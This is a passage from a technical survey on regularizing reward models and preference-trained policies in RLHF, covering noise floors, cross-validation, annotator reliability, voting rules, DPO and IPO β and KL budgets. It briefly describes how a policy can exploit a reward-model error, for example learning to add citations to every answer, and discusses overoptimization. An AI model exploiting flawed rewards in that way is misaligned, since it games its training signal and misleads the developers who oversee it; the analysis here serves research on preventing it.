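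Convergence in probability still allows rare but very large errors. Harrach and colleagues construct a case in which all n measurements err in the same direction with a probability of at least 10⁻ⁿ. The rule, which uses 1/√n as its estimate of δ here, then gives far too small a λ. The resulting error is so large that the mean squared error goes to infinity, even though the event becomes rarer as n grows. They fix this by keeping λ at or above 1/n. The mean squared error then also converges, provided the noise has a finite fourth moment, as it does for 0-or-1 labels.

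With preference data, a developer can estimate the noise by labeling pairs more than once. The sample variance of each pair's labels, averaged over pairs, gives the same Brier noise floor as the disagreement rate. A random sample of pairs is enough to estimate this average, so the developer doesn't need to relabel the whole dataset.

The convergence theory does not extend easily to such data. Harrach, Jahn and Potthast (2021), in *Regularising linear inverse problems under unknown non-Gaussian white noise allowing repeated measurements*, consider m measurement channels with n repetitions each. With a fixed safety factor, their convergence proof requires m/n to go to zero, and they show that the rule can fail otherwise. If each pair is a channel, the dataset of research reports has 5,651 channels with about three repetitions each, so m/n is nearly 1,900.

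A fixed safety factor of τ = 1.1 leaves a margin of 21 percent of the expected squared noise, and a real signal can go undetected within it, as in the earlier calculation with 10,000 measurements. A sharper threshold reduces the margin to √m/m, or 1.3 percent for 5,651 pairs. Harrach and colleagues suggest that such thresholds would work for any noise with a finite fourth moment, not only Gaussian noise. Labels meet that condition, but their variance differs from pair to pair, and the analysis does not cover that case.

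Repeated measurements can also show which parts of the data are noisiest. *Increasing the relative smoothness of stochastically sampled data* (Jahn, 2021) estimates the noise in each component separately and rescales the data before applying the discrepancy principle, so that noisy components count for less. The modified rule comes close to the best possible convergence rate. Two labels are too few to estimate the noise in a single pair, because they can only agree or disagree. But a developer could estimate a noise floor for each topic and give more weight to residuals on less noisy topics, for example weighting legal questions above the arts.

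### Testing each fit on held-out labels

Inverse problems often come with only one noisy measurement, but preference data consist of many separate labels, so a developer can set some aside for testing. In cross-validation, the developer divides the labels into, say, ten parts, fits the model on nine of them for each candidate λ, and computes the log loss on the tenth. The developer repeats this until each part has been the test set once, then selects the λ with the lowest average loss.

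Choosing λ by held-out log loss requires no estimate of the noise. The entropy part of the expected loss on a held-out label is the same for every λ, so it doesn't affect which λ has the lowest loss. Noise does affect which λ has the lowest training loss, because the model has fitted some of the noise in the training labels. Cross-validation avoids the veto because it assumes that the noise in the held-out labels is independent of the noise in the rest.

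Comparing two fits is also more precise than comparing one fit with an estimated floor. Suppose one model predicts every probability exactly and another is off by e on every pair. On n held-out labels with a noise floor of 0.143, their Brier scores differ by e² on average, with a standard error of about 0.76e/√n. With 10,000 labels, the difference equals one standard error when e is 0.008. When one fit is compared with the estimated floor, e must reach 0.048 to meet the same standard. Halving the smallest detectable error takes four times as many labels when comparing two fits on held-out data, and sixteen times as many when comparing one fit with the floor.

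In single-pass training, the model can score each new batch of labels before training on it, so measuring held-out loss takes almost no extra work and no labels have to be set aside. The early scores come from a model that has barely started training, so a developer would compare runs on the last tenth of the labels, with the same label order in every run. To decide whether a second pass would help, the developer needs labels that the model has not trained on.

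The result also depends on how the developer splits the data. In the hundred-pair example, each gap is fitted separately, so training on some pairs doesn't help the model predict others. If the developer holds out whole pairs, the model predicts 0.5 for each of them, and the held-out loss is 0.693 for every λ. If each pair has a second label and the developer holds out those labels instead, the loss is lowest at a gap of 0.43, the correct value. But 100 labels are too few to find this minimum reliably, because the improvement over an untrained model is 0.023 nats, with a standard error of 0.021.

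Real reward models share features between pairs, so either split can be informative. Holding out second labels tests how well the model predicts people's views of answers it has already seen. If the model will score new prompts, the developer should hold out whole prompts, because other comparisons of the same answers would otherwise remain in the training set and make the fit look better than it is.

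A harder problem is that rare comparisons barely affect the average loss. In the three-answer example, the first answer is compared with the second 1,000 times and with the third only once, when the third is wrongly labeled as better. Suppose training minimizes the total log loss plus λ times the sum of squared scores.

- With λ = 1, the first answer scores 0.11 above the third.
- With λ = 0.01, the third answer scores 3.0 above the first.

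This choice of λ determines which answer a trained policy prefers, but cross-validation is no help in making it. The 1,000 common labels determine the score gap between the two answers they compare so precisely that the two penalties differ by less than 0.00001 nats per label in expected loss. When the single rare label is in the test set, the model has no data on the third answer and scores it near zero under either penalty, so the loss on that label is about 0.97 in both cases. The discrepancy principle also relies on an average over all labels and would do no better. Additional comparisons of the third answer would help far more than a better rule for choosing λ.

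### What held-out loss leaves out

Held-out loss measures prediction error rather than reconstruction error, which is the distance between the estimated scores and the true ones. An error in a direction with singular value a is multiplied by a in the predictions, so errors in poorly measured directions, where a is small, have little effect on the loss.

In the two-unknown example, prediction error is lowest near λ = 0.05. The predicted measurements then miss the noiseless ones by only 0.025, but the estimate of the second unknown is off by 0.25. Reconstruction error is lowest at λ = 0.11, about twice as large, but it only falls from 0.25 to 0.23. In Blanchard and Mücke's theory for random samples, the same choice of λ gives the best convergence rate for both kinds of error. A greater danger than choosing the wrong λ is that a low prediction error makes the scores look more accurate than they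 are.

For a reward model, the poorly measured directions are differences between answers that annotators rarely had to judge. Suppose that only one answer cites sources in 1 percent of pairs, that people don't care about citations, and that the model's reward for the answer with citations is too high by 2. This error raises the loss by 0.43 nats on each of those pairs, but by only 0.0043 nats on average across all pairs. At 71.4 percent agreement between annotators, that average is less than 2 percent of a perfect model's improvement over coin flipping. A policy trained on these rewards could still learn to add citations to every answer.

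A developer can look for such mistakes by asking annotators to compare answers from the trained policy and computing the reward model's loss on those labels separately. This tests the reward model on the kinds of answers it will have to score. But the result applies only to the policy that wrote the answers, so further training would require new labels.

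## What changes when annotators differ in reliability or in taste?

So far, each pair of answers has had a single preference probability, the share of annotators who would prefer answer A. If that share is one half, the annotators may all be undecided, or they may be split into two groups with firm, opposite views. A second round of labels can distinguish these cases only if it comes from the same people, because undecided people often change their choice and people with firm views rarely do.

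### Two kinds of repeated label

Suppose annotator j prefers A with probability p_j, and let m be the average of these probabilities over a large pool. As before, half the disagreement rate between labels from different people estimates the floor for a pooled model, m(1 − m). For two independent labels from annotator j, half the disagreement rate estimates p_j(1 − p_j). Averaging this over annotators gives

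average of p_j(1 − p_j) = m(1 − m) − variance of p_j between annotators

The equation holds because the average of p_j² is m² plus the variance. A developer who collects both kinds of repeated label can therefore find the variance between annotators by subtraction.

If two annotators label equal numbers of pairs, and the careful one picks the worse answer 10 percent of the time and the careless one 40 percent, a pooled model can do no better than predict 0.75 for the better answer. Its noise floor is 0.1875. A model that is given the annotator's identity can predict 0.9 for the careful annotator and 0.6 for the careless one, which gives floors of 0.09 and 0.24, or 0.165 on average. The difference of 0.0225 between the pooled floor and this average is the variance between annotators, 0.15².

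In a pool this small, estimating the pooled floor from the labels of two different people gives too high a value, because the calculation never compares an annotator with themselves. The two annotators disagree on 42 percent of pairs, and half of that gives an estimate of 0.21. The estimate exceeds the floor by the variance between annotators divided by one less than the number of annotators. For the 16 experts who judged Lv and colleagues' research reports, the excess would be a fifteenth of the variance.

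The right δ thus depends on whether the model is given the annotator's identity. If people relabel their own pairs and the developer uses the resulting 0.165 as the target for a pooled model, the model can reach it only by fitting noise. If the developer instead uses 0.1875 for a model that is given the annotator's identity, the model can meet the target by predicting 0.75 for everyone, without learning how the annotators differ.

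### One threshold for unequal annotators

An average can be correct even when it combines two errors that cancel. In another illustrative calculation, each pair has one label, half the labels come from each annotator, and the model can set every score gap freely. Training treats all labels alike, so every score gap grows at the same rate in the direction of its label. The training Brier score reaches the correct average floor, 0.165, when each gap is 0.38.

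| Rule for stopping | Gap after a careful label | Gap after a careless label | Mean log loss on a fresh label from the same annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
| One threshold for all labels | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.647 |
| Each label weighted by its noise | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.616 |
| A separate threshold for each annotator | 0.85 | 0.04 | 0.601 |
| Best possible gaps | 1.52 | 0.08 | 0.582 |

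With one threshold, the model underfits the careful annotator and overfits the careless one. Its log loss on the careless annotator's fresh labels is 0.703, which is worse than the untrained model's.

The usual remedy for uneven noise in inverse problems is to divide each residual by the size of its own noise, as Jahn does when rescaling noisy components. For preferences, the developer would divide each label's log loss and squared residual by that annotator's noise floor. A perfect model then has an average weighted residual of 1, so fitting stops when the average reaches 1. Using a separate threshold for each annotator works better in this example, because training on the careless labels stops almost immediately.

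Separate thresholds are harder to apply to a neural network because all the labels share its parameters, and the model will rarely meet every threshold at the same point in training. A developer could drop an annotator's labels once the residual on them reaches that annotator's threshold, and continue training on the rest. No published test of this seems to exist.

Both remedies require an estimate of each annotator's noise floor, and that estimate is poor when there are few labels. Suppose the careful annotator labels five pairs twice. With probability 0.37, they give the same label both times on all five pairs, so the estimated floor is zero and fitting to their labels never stops. With 20 repeated pairs, the standard errors are 0.043 for the careful annotator's floor and 0.056 for the careless one's. The true difference of 0.15 is only about twice the standard error of the estimated difference.

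The residual is also uncertain. On ten labels from the careful annotator, a perfect model's Brier score has a standard error of 0.076, almost as large as the floor. Separate thresholds for each annotator therefore suit datasets in which a few people each label hundreds of pairs.

### Estimating reliability from agreement with others

Most datasets contain no repeated labels from the same annotator, so the usual methods infer reliability from how well each person's labels fit everyone else's. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) describes two ways to add a reliability parameter to the Bradley-Terry model. One gives each annotator a probability q of reporting the label that the model would generate:

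P(A preferred to B) = q × σ(gap) + (1 − q) × (1 − σ(gap))

Two models describe how reliable an annotator is. The first flips the annotator's choice with probability 1 − q. The second multiplies the reward gap between the two answers by a personal coefficient, which is 1/s when it is positive. The models differ most on easy pairs, where the gap is large. An annotator with q = 0.9 picks the worse answer 32 percent of the time at a gap of 1 and about 10 percent of the time at a gap of 6 or more. An annotator with s = 2 does so 38 percent of the time at a gap of 1 but only 5 percent at a gap of 6. The first model suits people who sometimes click without reading, and the second suits people who find close calls hard.

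Comparisons can reveal the ratio of two annotators' noise scales, though not the overall scale. If two people judge the same gap and err 10 and 40 percent of the time, their log-odds of answering correctly are 2.20 and 0.41, so the second has a noise scale 5.4 times as large. If an annotator's coefficient can also be negative, to allow for someone who reverses every label, then flipping the sign of every score and every coefficient leaves all the probabilities unchanged. The developer therefore has to assume that most annotators do not reverse their labels.

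A single number per person may be too simple. Liu and colleagues point out that the same annotator can be reliable on some kinds of prompt and unreliable on others. They describe extensions in which the noise scale varies with the type of prompt or depends on the annotator's background, but these extensions leave fewer labels to estimate each parameter.

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, estimate a confusion matrix for each annotator. It lists the probability of each recorded label (A, tie or B) for each possible true preference. Neither the matrices nor the true preferences are known, so their method alternates between two steps:

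1. Using the current matrices, compute the probability of each true preference for every pair.
2. Using those probabilities, recompute each annotator's matrix from the labels they gave.

Each round raises the likelihood of the data, until the estimates settle at a local optimum. In effect, annotators' votes are weighted by their estimated reliability. In a two-way choice where neither option is favored in advance, one vote for A from someone who is right 90 percent of the time outweighs five votes for B from people who are right 60 percent of the time.

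Huang and colleagues applied this to MultiPref (10,461 comparisons by 227 annotators) and HelpSteer2 (11,824 comparisons). HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its annotators, so they used each label's position in the record as a stand-in. They then trained policies directly on the inferred preferences, giving more weight to pairs on which reliable annotators agreed. Across two base models, three training methods and three measures of quality, their method improved 32 of 36 results, 15 of them by a statistically significant margin.

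Most of the benefit seems to come from the inferred labels. For one model trained on MultiPref, the length-corrected win rate on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark rose from 35.6 to 38.3 percent. It was 35.8 percent without the reliability estimates and 37.5 percent without the extra weighting. The method also discarded 29 percent of MultiPref pairs as ties, compared with 12 percent under simple voting, so part of the gain may come from removing doubtful pairs. Removing the pairs in which annotators reported the least confidence raised the win rate only to 36.1 percent.

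The reliability scores need careful interpretation. Huang and colleagues traced most of the lowest scores on MultiPref to annotators who gave very few labels. Each score is also the average of three accuracies, one for each possible true preference, including a tie. An annotator who never records a tie can therefore score at most 0.67. The mean score on MultiPref was 0.646, just below that maximum.

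### Borrowing strength from the other annotators

Empirical-Bayes shrinkage is a standard answer to the problem of few labels. It combines a person's own estimate with the average over everyone:

estimate = w × own estimate + (1 − w) × average, where w = (variance between people) / (variance between people + sampling variance)

The sampling variance falls as a person provides more labels, so the formula gradually gives more weight to their own data. The formula prevents the worst failure described above when it is applied to noise floors. If half the pool is like the careful annotator and half is like the careless one, five repeated pairs give w = 0.36. An annotator who agreed with themselves all five times would then get a floor of 0.105 instead of zero.

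*PEBS* (Raj, 2026) tests shrinkage on ratings from 0 to 100, not on noise floors. Raj trained a reward model on the pooled preferences in PRISM, then fitted a straight line for each of 1,394 people to convert the model's reward into that person's rating. The typical error on held-out ratings was 25.5 points with one line for everyone, 23.7 with separate lines, and 23.3 when the separate lines were shrunk toward the average.

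Shrinkage began to beat the common line once a person had given five ratings, while separate lines needed about 20 to match the common line. At around three ratings, shrinkage did worse than the common line, probably because the sampling variance that determines w is hard to estimate from so little data.

These gains carry over only in part to preference labels. Most of the improvement came from shrinking the offsets, which cancel when one person compares two answers. Adding the slopes contributed about one of the 8.6 percentage points. Raj's correction lowered the average log loss on held-out preference pairs by 5.7 percent, but the median change was close to zero. On MultiPref, where people chose from an ordered scale of preferences, his formula predicted an 18 percent improvement, but the actual improvement was 0.5 percent. As long as the slope is positive, the correction can't change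 which answer a person's line ranks higher, so accuracy on pairs stayed at 68.3 percent.

Shrinkage made predictions worse for 28 percent of people. It pulls hardest on the estimates for people with the fewest ratings, and Raj warns that if those people come mostly from underrepresented groups, shrinkage will move their estimates toward the majority's. Replacing individual estimates with demographic ones would not help much. Of the six traits he examined, only gender had a detectable effect, and it explained under 2 percent of the variation in offsets.

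### When disagreement is a difference of values

All these methods treat disagreement with the consensus as at least partly error. An annotator who slips 10 percent of the time but wants the opposite of what the majority wants on a third of all pairs will choose the majority's answer 63 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for the careless annotator. A method that judges people by their agreement with others will give both about the same low weight. Huang and colleagues assume one latent true preference per pair, though they describe it as a statistical summary rather than the single correct answer.

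Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, argue that when people hold conflicting values, fitting a reward model involves both estimating their preferences and deciding how to combine them, as a voting rule does. Suppose 60 percent of people rank three answers A, B, C, the other 40 percent rank them B, C, A, and everyone labels consistently. The noise floor is zero for repeated labels from the same person but 0.16 for labels pooled across people, all of it due to disagreement about values.

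If annotators compare all three pairs equally often, the Bradley-Terry fit scores B 0.31 above A, although 60 percent of people prefer A to both alternatives. The fit's Brier score is 0.191, which is also above the pooled floor. B comes first because the fit ranks answers by their average share of wins, which is 0.7 for B, 0.6 for A and 0.2 for C. This is the Borda rule, an eighteenth-century voting method that favors broadly acceptable answers over divisive ones.

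A stronger fitting penalty doesn't change the order. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that the Borda ranking survives a penalty on squared scores, and *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) shows that the average win rates determine the penalized scores completely. The reason is visible when the derivative of the penalized loss is set to zero. For each answer,

observed win rate = predicted win rate + constant × λ × score

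The right side rises with the score, so an answer that wins more often must have a higher score, whatever λ is. In the example, a very strong penalty shrinks the scores of A, B and C until they are proportional to 0.1, 0.2 and −0.3, with B still first. This assumes that each answer has its own free score and that annotators compare all pairs equally often. λ then changes how far apart the scores are, but not whose preferences determine the ranking.

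Combining labels before training, by contrast, can change the winner. If the developer replaces each pair's labels with the majority vote, perhaps to reduce noise, A wins both of its contests and comes first, so the winner changes from the 40 percent's favorite to the 60 percent's. Halpern and colleagues identify this method as the Copeland rule, which counts majority victories.

Regularization has more effect under a different voting rule, the von Neumann winner. This is a distribution over answers that wins at least half the time on average against any other distribution. In the example it always chooses A, and when majorities form a cycle it mixes several answers. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) notes that this rule is the target of Nash learning from human feedback, which trains a policy to win such comparisons without fitting scores. *Regularization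 in the Axiomatic Approach to Learning from Human Preferences* (ICML 2026) proves that a penalty for moving away from the reference policy improves the fairness properties of the von Neumann winner. The Borda rule still violates key fairness properties with the same kind of penalty.

This result is evidence against the idea that enough regularization will make a standard reward model fair to conflicting groups. But it doesn't establish that A is the better answer in the example, since 40 percent of people rank A last and nobody ranks B last. Choosing between the rules means judging whether broad support matters more than a majority.

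Another response is to keep the disagreement. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) train several reward models so that the weighted share of models preferring each answer matches the share of annotators who prefer it. Two models with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 would reproduce the example exactly. On four datasets, ensembles of two to four models matched annotators' votes better than any single model that picks one answer per pair could. That is a weak baseline, since a Bradley-Terry model can also predict a 60–40 split on a single pair.

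The same paper proves that even a perfectly calibrated ensemble has a noise floor, which falls as more people label each pair. It also notes that infinitely many mixtures of people can produce the same vote shares if nobody records who gave which label.

Removing inconsistency doesn't always help, either. A perfectly consistent person's labels show which answer they prefer but not how strongly, whereas an inconsistent person's labels give some information about strength because they waver more when they care less. The survey by Halpern and colleagues reports a worst-case bound that reflects this, for rewards between 0 and 1 and one comparison per person. When s is small, the average reward under any rule can be lower than the best possible by a factor of about 1/(2s), and under Bradley-Terry training without a KL penalty by a factor of at least about 1/s. For s = 0.1, these factors are roughly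 5 and 10.

### How far repeated labels can separate error from taste

Two of the annotators above agree with the majority about equally often, but asking them to judge the same pairs again can distinguish them. The one with minority tastes contradicts themselves on 18 percent of repeated pairs, and the careless one on 48 percent. A developer could keep the first annotator's labels at full weight and reduce the weight of the second's.

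Self-consistency has so far been measured only in small samples. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people returned after three days and repeated 75 comparisons of chatbot answers to their own questions, with their earlier choices hidden. They preferred the same answer 68 percent of the time, which implies a noise floor of about 0.16 with a standard error of at least 0.027. Agreement was 74 percent where they had first called one answer much better and 59 percent where they had called it slightly better. Each person judged answers to their own questions, so the study did not measure disagreement between people. The result suggests that a noise floor of this size can arise without any difference in taste.

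In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured how closely annotators agreed with themselves and with each other, though they collected ratings of how similar two texts were, not preferences. When annotators rated 24 pairs for similarity in meaning a second time, after a delay and in reversed order, every new rating was within one point of the old one on a five-point scale. Two different annotators came that close only 81.5 percent of the time. Some of the disagreement between people therefore seems to reflect lasting differences in how they judge.

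Memory can distort the test. If annotators repeat half of their earlier answers from memory, self-disagreement falls by half. In the example with the careful and careless annotators, the estimated floor for repeated labels from one person would drop from 0.165 to 0.083. The apparent variance between them would rise from 0.0225 to 0.105, so carelessness would look like a difference in taste. Waiting longer between the two labels reduces this problem but gives people time to change their minds, which raises self-disagreement.

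Reversing the order of the answers when a pair is repeated makes remembering by position less useful. It also exposes anyone who always picks the first answer, because that person will contradict themselves on every pair. It does not detect other habits, such as always choosing the longer answer without reading it, which produces perfectly consistent choices.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) challenge noise models in *Position*, arguing that many labels express no preference at all. In PRISM, one person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. PRISM annotators rated identical or nearly identical exchanges twice in 683 cases, and the two ratings differed by at least 15 points in 20 percent of them. The researchers examined 44 such inconsistencies in exactly repeated exchanges and judged that 25 reflected no real opinion, 14 reflected opinions formed on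 the spot, and only one reflected a genuine but unsettled view. These counts cover only ratings already found to be inconsistent, and they depend on how the researchers read each case.

In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, the less consistent half of the annotators rated content an average of 13 points less harmful on a 100-point scale than the other half did. Removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's judgment on 18.6 percent of prompts. A ceiling effect may account for part of this, since someone who rates nearly everything at 100 has little room to be inconsistent. But if the pattern is real, weighting labels by consistency also shifts the result toward stricter annotators.

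Dividing each residual by its noise has the same side effect. Suppose half the annotators prefer A 90 percent of the time and the other half prefer B 60 percent of the time. The whole pool then prefers A 65 percent of the time, but a model fitted with the resulting weights would predict 76 percent. A developer who wants to represent the whole pool should therefore leave the labels unweighted during training and use the separate noise floors only to check the fit.

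Ghafouri and colleagues accept that noise models with parameters for each annotator could account for much of the inconsistency, but they object that different failures need different treatment. A label with no opinion behind it should be dropped or given little weight, while a label distorted by confusing instructions should be addressed by improving the instructions. They also concede that consistency tests can't detect annotators who understand the question differently. An annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will answer consistently, and so will one who always takes it to mean "supportive". They will seem to differ in values until someone asks them how they read the instructions.

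## Can the same rule set the pull toward the reference policy?

The rules so far set how closely the scores fit the labels. In the standard methods, they can't also set the KL coefficient β, which acts on the policy. A developer would have to choose the largest β that keeps the residual near the noise level, but the best achievable residual is the same for every β.

### Why the residual doesn't depend on β

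In two-stage training, the residual doesn't depend on β, because it comes from the reward model's scores, which are fixed before β is used. Recovering the scores from the trained policy gives the same residual, because multiplying the shift in two answers' log-odds from the reference policy by β gives the same score gap at every β.

A developer could get a residual that does depend on β by treating the policy's odds as predictions of people's choices. If 73 percent of people prefer answer A to answer B, this residual is smallest when the policy also favors A 73 percent of the time, which happens at β = 1. But accurate scores would lead to β = 1 whether they were fitted to a thousand labels or a million, so β would not reflect how reliable the scores are. The policy would also copy the frequencies of people's choices, including their mistakes.

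Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, skips the reward model and trains the policy on the labels. Here β is part of the loss, so the residual might seem to depend on it. The derivation starts from the optimal policy for a given reward, π(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(y) = β ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + β ln Z

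Z is the same for all answers to a prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from another. Let h be the log-ratio gap between two answers:

h = ln(π(A)/π_ref(A)) − ln(π(B)/π_ref(B))

Then r(A) − r(B) = βh, and the log loss for a label that prefers A becomes

−ln σ(βh)

Minimizing this loss amounts to fitting a reward model whose scores are β times the policy's log ratios. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) prove in *Generalized Preference Optimization* that both methods produce the same policy if each reaches its minimum, with log loss and with many other losses.

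Suppose the policy can give the answers any probabilities. Then, at any β, it can produce the score gaps that fit the labels best by setting each h to its gap divided by β. The smallest achievable loss is therefore the same for every β, and only the policy's distance from the reference changes. The table shows this for a pair with a true gap of 1, many labels, and a reference policy that gives both answers equal probability.

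| β | Log-ratio gap h | Policy's probability of the better answer | KL divergence | Log loss | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.52 | 0.001 | 0.58 | 0.197 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.11 | 0.58 | 0.197 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.33 | 0.58 | 0.197 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.99995 | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.197 |

If the pair has only one label, the loss keeps falling toward zero as h grows, at every β. β is meant to keep the policy near the reference, but in this case even a large β fails to do so.

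Identity preference optimization (IPO) addresses this failure, as Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, explain in a survey of such methods. It uses a squared loss, which for a label that prefers A is (h − 1/(2β))². If a share p of the labels prefer A, the expected loss is

p(h − 1/(2β))² + (1 − p)(h + 1/(2β))²

The minimum lies at h = (2p − 1)/(2β), where the loss is p(1 − p)/β². For a pair with unanimous labels, h is 1/(2β) instead of infinite. At β = 0.1, the policy then raises the odds of the preferred answer by a factor of e^5, or about 148.

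The minimum loss of IPO depends on β only because β changes the units. IPO treats each label as a measurement of h that equals either 1/(2β) or −1/(2β). The variance of this measurement is p(1 − p)/β², which is also the minimum loss, so both shrink together as β grows. Tang and colleagues write the loss as (βh − 1)², and with this scaling the minimum is 4p(1 − p) for every β.

Comparing the first version of the loss with a fixed target would be a mistake. The residual falls as β rises, so every sufficiently large β would pass the test. The discrepancy principle would then select an infinite β, which would keep the policy at the reference policy.

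### When a penalty does change the residual

The argument assumes that the policy can move far enough to fit the labels. Suppose instead that no log-ratio gap can exceed 5 and that the true score gap is 1. The policy can then match people's preferences only if β is at least 0.2. At β = 0.1, the largest possible score gap is 0.5, and the Brier score rises from 0.197 to 0.208. Here the residual grows as β falls, the reverse of ordinary regularization, so the discrepancy principle would again give an infinite β.

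A restriction makes no difference if it leaves the size of the gaps free. In a log-linear policy, h is a weighted sum of features, and dividing all the weights by β gives the same fit at every β. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) describes a more general case, in which each policy in the class corresponds to a reward function. DPO is then equivalent to fitting the reward by maximum likelihood and applying β afterward.

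A residual rule can work for objectives that add a KL penalty directly to the data-fit term. Raheja and Pochhi describe one such objective, HyPO, which adds a separately weighted KL divergence, measured on new answers from the policy, to the DPO loss on existing labels. This weight behaves like λ in Tikhonov regularization. For the pair in the table at β = 1, adding a KL penalty with a weight of 1 reduces h from 1 to 0.48 and raises the Brier score from 0.197 to 0.209. A developer could increase the weight until the Brier score reached the target set by the noise floor.

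But the Brier score covers only the labeled answers, and the KL penalty matters mostly for the unlabeled ones. Huang and colleagues examine a related objective, which adds a term that rewards the policy for keeping high probability on the reference policy's answers. They prove that this objective does not, in general, protect against overoptimization.

### What β does when training is unfinished

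Training usually stops before the loss reaches its minimum. The residual then depends on β, because β changes how fast the policy learns. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (Kruzhilov, 2026) separates this effect from β's other effects.

He first points out that the coefficient in the DPO loss combines two quantities. If annotators have a noise scale s, the number that multiplies h in the loss is

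KL penalty weight / s

A coefficient of 0.1 could mean a penalty weight of 0.1 with s = 1, or a weight of 0.2 with s = 2. We can't tell these cases apart from the labels, because comparisons don't determine s. By convention, s is usually set to 1, which makes the coefficient equal to the penalty weight β.

The coefficient β also rescales the gradient. The derivative of the loss with respect to h is −βσ(−βh), which is −β/2 at the start of training, when h is zero. Under plain gradient descent, halving β therefore halves the first step. Kruzhilov confirmed this scaling by training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on the HelpSteer3 dataset. The initial gradient divided by β varied by only about 2 percent over a twentyfold range of β.

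A smaller β thus allows the policy to move further but slows its movement. At a fixed learning rate, the KL divergence was greatest at an intermediate β:

| β | KL divergence per token | Mean log-ratio gap on validation pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0.04 | 16 |
| 0.001 | 0.35 | 28 |
| 0.0025 | 1.00 | 152 |
| 0.01 | 0.54 | 75 |
| 0.04 | 0.13 | 29 |
| 0.3 | 0.01 | 12 |

Kruzhilov explains this shape with a simple model in which training on a pair effectively stops once its gradient falls below some threshold c. Setting βσ(−βh) equal to c gives

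h = (1/β) ln(β/c − 1)

If β is below 2c, the gradient is too small from the start and the policy barely moves. The gap h is largest at β ≈ 4.6c and declines as β increases further. The observed peak implies c is about 0.0006, and fitting the whole curve gives a similar value. But both estimates come from the data the model is supposed to explain, and the model matches only the curve's shape. It predicts a peak height of about 460, three times the observed mean gap.

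Adaptive optimizers such as AdamW, which most developers use, divide each step by the recent size of the gradients. This hides the effect at common values of β, between 0.01 and 0.2. In runs with AdamW on another dataset, UltraFeedback, the policy stayed close to the reference when β was one millionth or less.

Kruzhilov also compared two runs on UltraFeedback. One used β = 0.01 and a learning rate of 0.001, and the other used twice the β and half the learning rate. Their validation losses were nearly identical, but their KL divergences differed by a factor of about 3, and their win rates on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark differed by about 14 percentage points. A similar pair of runs on HelpSteer3, also with nearly identical losses, had KL divergences that differed by a factor of about 10.

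The runs in each pair also differed in learning rate, so they do not isolate the effect of β, but they do show that a test on the residual can give the same result for two very different policies. The loss depends only on the product βh, so when two runs have the same product, the one with half the β has gaps twice as large. A developer could still use the discrepancy principle to decide when to stop DPO training at a given β, but that would control only βh, not h itself.

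Kruzhilov's remedy is to subtract ln 2 from the loss and divide by β. This keeps the same minimum and removes β from the size of the initial gradient. The new loss also distinguishes runs that the old one could not and makes training easier to monitor. It doesn't help in choosing β with a residual rule, because the same transformation applies to the noise floor.

### A KL budget that grows with the data

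A developer setting the pull toward the reference policy needs to know how far to trust the scores on answers the policy will write. One option is to fix a KL budget K, the largest KL divergence the policy may reach, and adjust β to meet it. The budget doesn't depend on the units of the scores. If the scores of the reference policy's answers are normally distributed with standard deviation S, the trained policy's KL divergence is S²/(2β²), so doubling both S and β leaves it unchanged.

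Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, study how the budget should grow with the number of comparisons, M. In their model, the true rewards of all possible answers are independent draws from one normal distribution. Each prompt makes a random fraction f of these answers relevant, and the labels may cover any M pairs that were chosen without knowledge of the rewards. Measured in standard deviations of the true reward, the policy's average gain over the reference is at most

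√(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2fM)})

Two separate arguments lead to this bound. The first limits the gain from a given KL budget. The reference policy's choice is independent of the rewards, so the reward of its answer has a normal distribution. By a standard inequality, a policy at KL divergence K can raise the average reward by at most K/t + t/2 for any positive t. This limit is smallest at t = √(2K), where it equals √(2K).

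The second argument limits the gain from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2fM are relevant to a given prompt. The labels give no information about any other answer, so its expected reward is the average. Even given the exact rewards of the compared answers, a policy could do no better than pick the best of them. The expected maximum of that many normal draws is at most √(2 ln(1 + 2fM)).

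To show that a policy can come close to the bound, Aouad and colleagues take about √(2M) answers and compare every pair once. Without noise, the labels give a complete ranking. The policy draws about e^K of the relevant answers at random and chooses the highest-ranked one, which keeps its KL divergence within K. For large K and M, the gain approaches

√(2 × min{K, ln(f√(2M))})

The logarithm here grows half as fast as the one in the upper bound, so the two results differ by a factor of at most about √2.

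The KL budget K should therefore grow like ln(fM). A smaller budget gives up some of the possible gain, and a larger one risks overoptimization. Ten times as many comparisons would justify about 2.3 more nats of KL divergence, or about 1.15 by the more cautious formula. The reward grows slowly with the number of comparisons. With f = 0.01, going from 10,000 to 1,000,000 raises the upper bound on the gain from 3.3 to 4.5 standard deviations.

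The noise scale doesn't appear in this rule. When labels are noisy, Aouad and colleagues rank each answer by its share of wins, and the errors average out as the number of comparisons per answer grows. The noise scale affects only how much data the ranking needs, and the proof estimates that amount very loosely. When the noise scale equals the standard deviation of the rewards, the proof's bound on the loss from ranking errors falls below one standard deviation only at about 10^70 comparisons.

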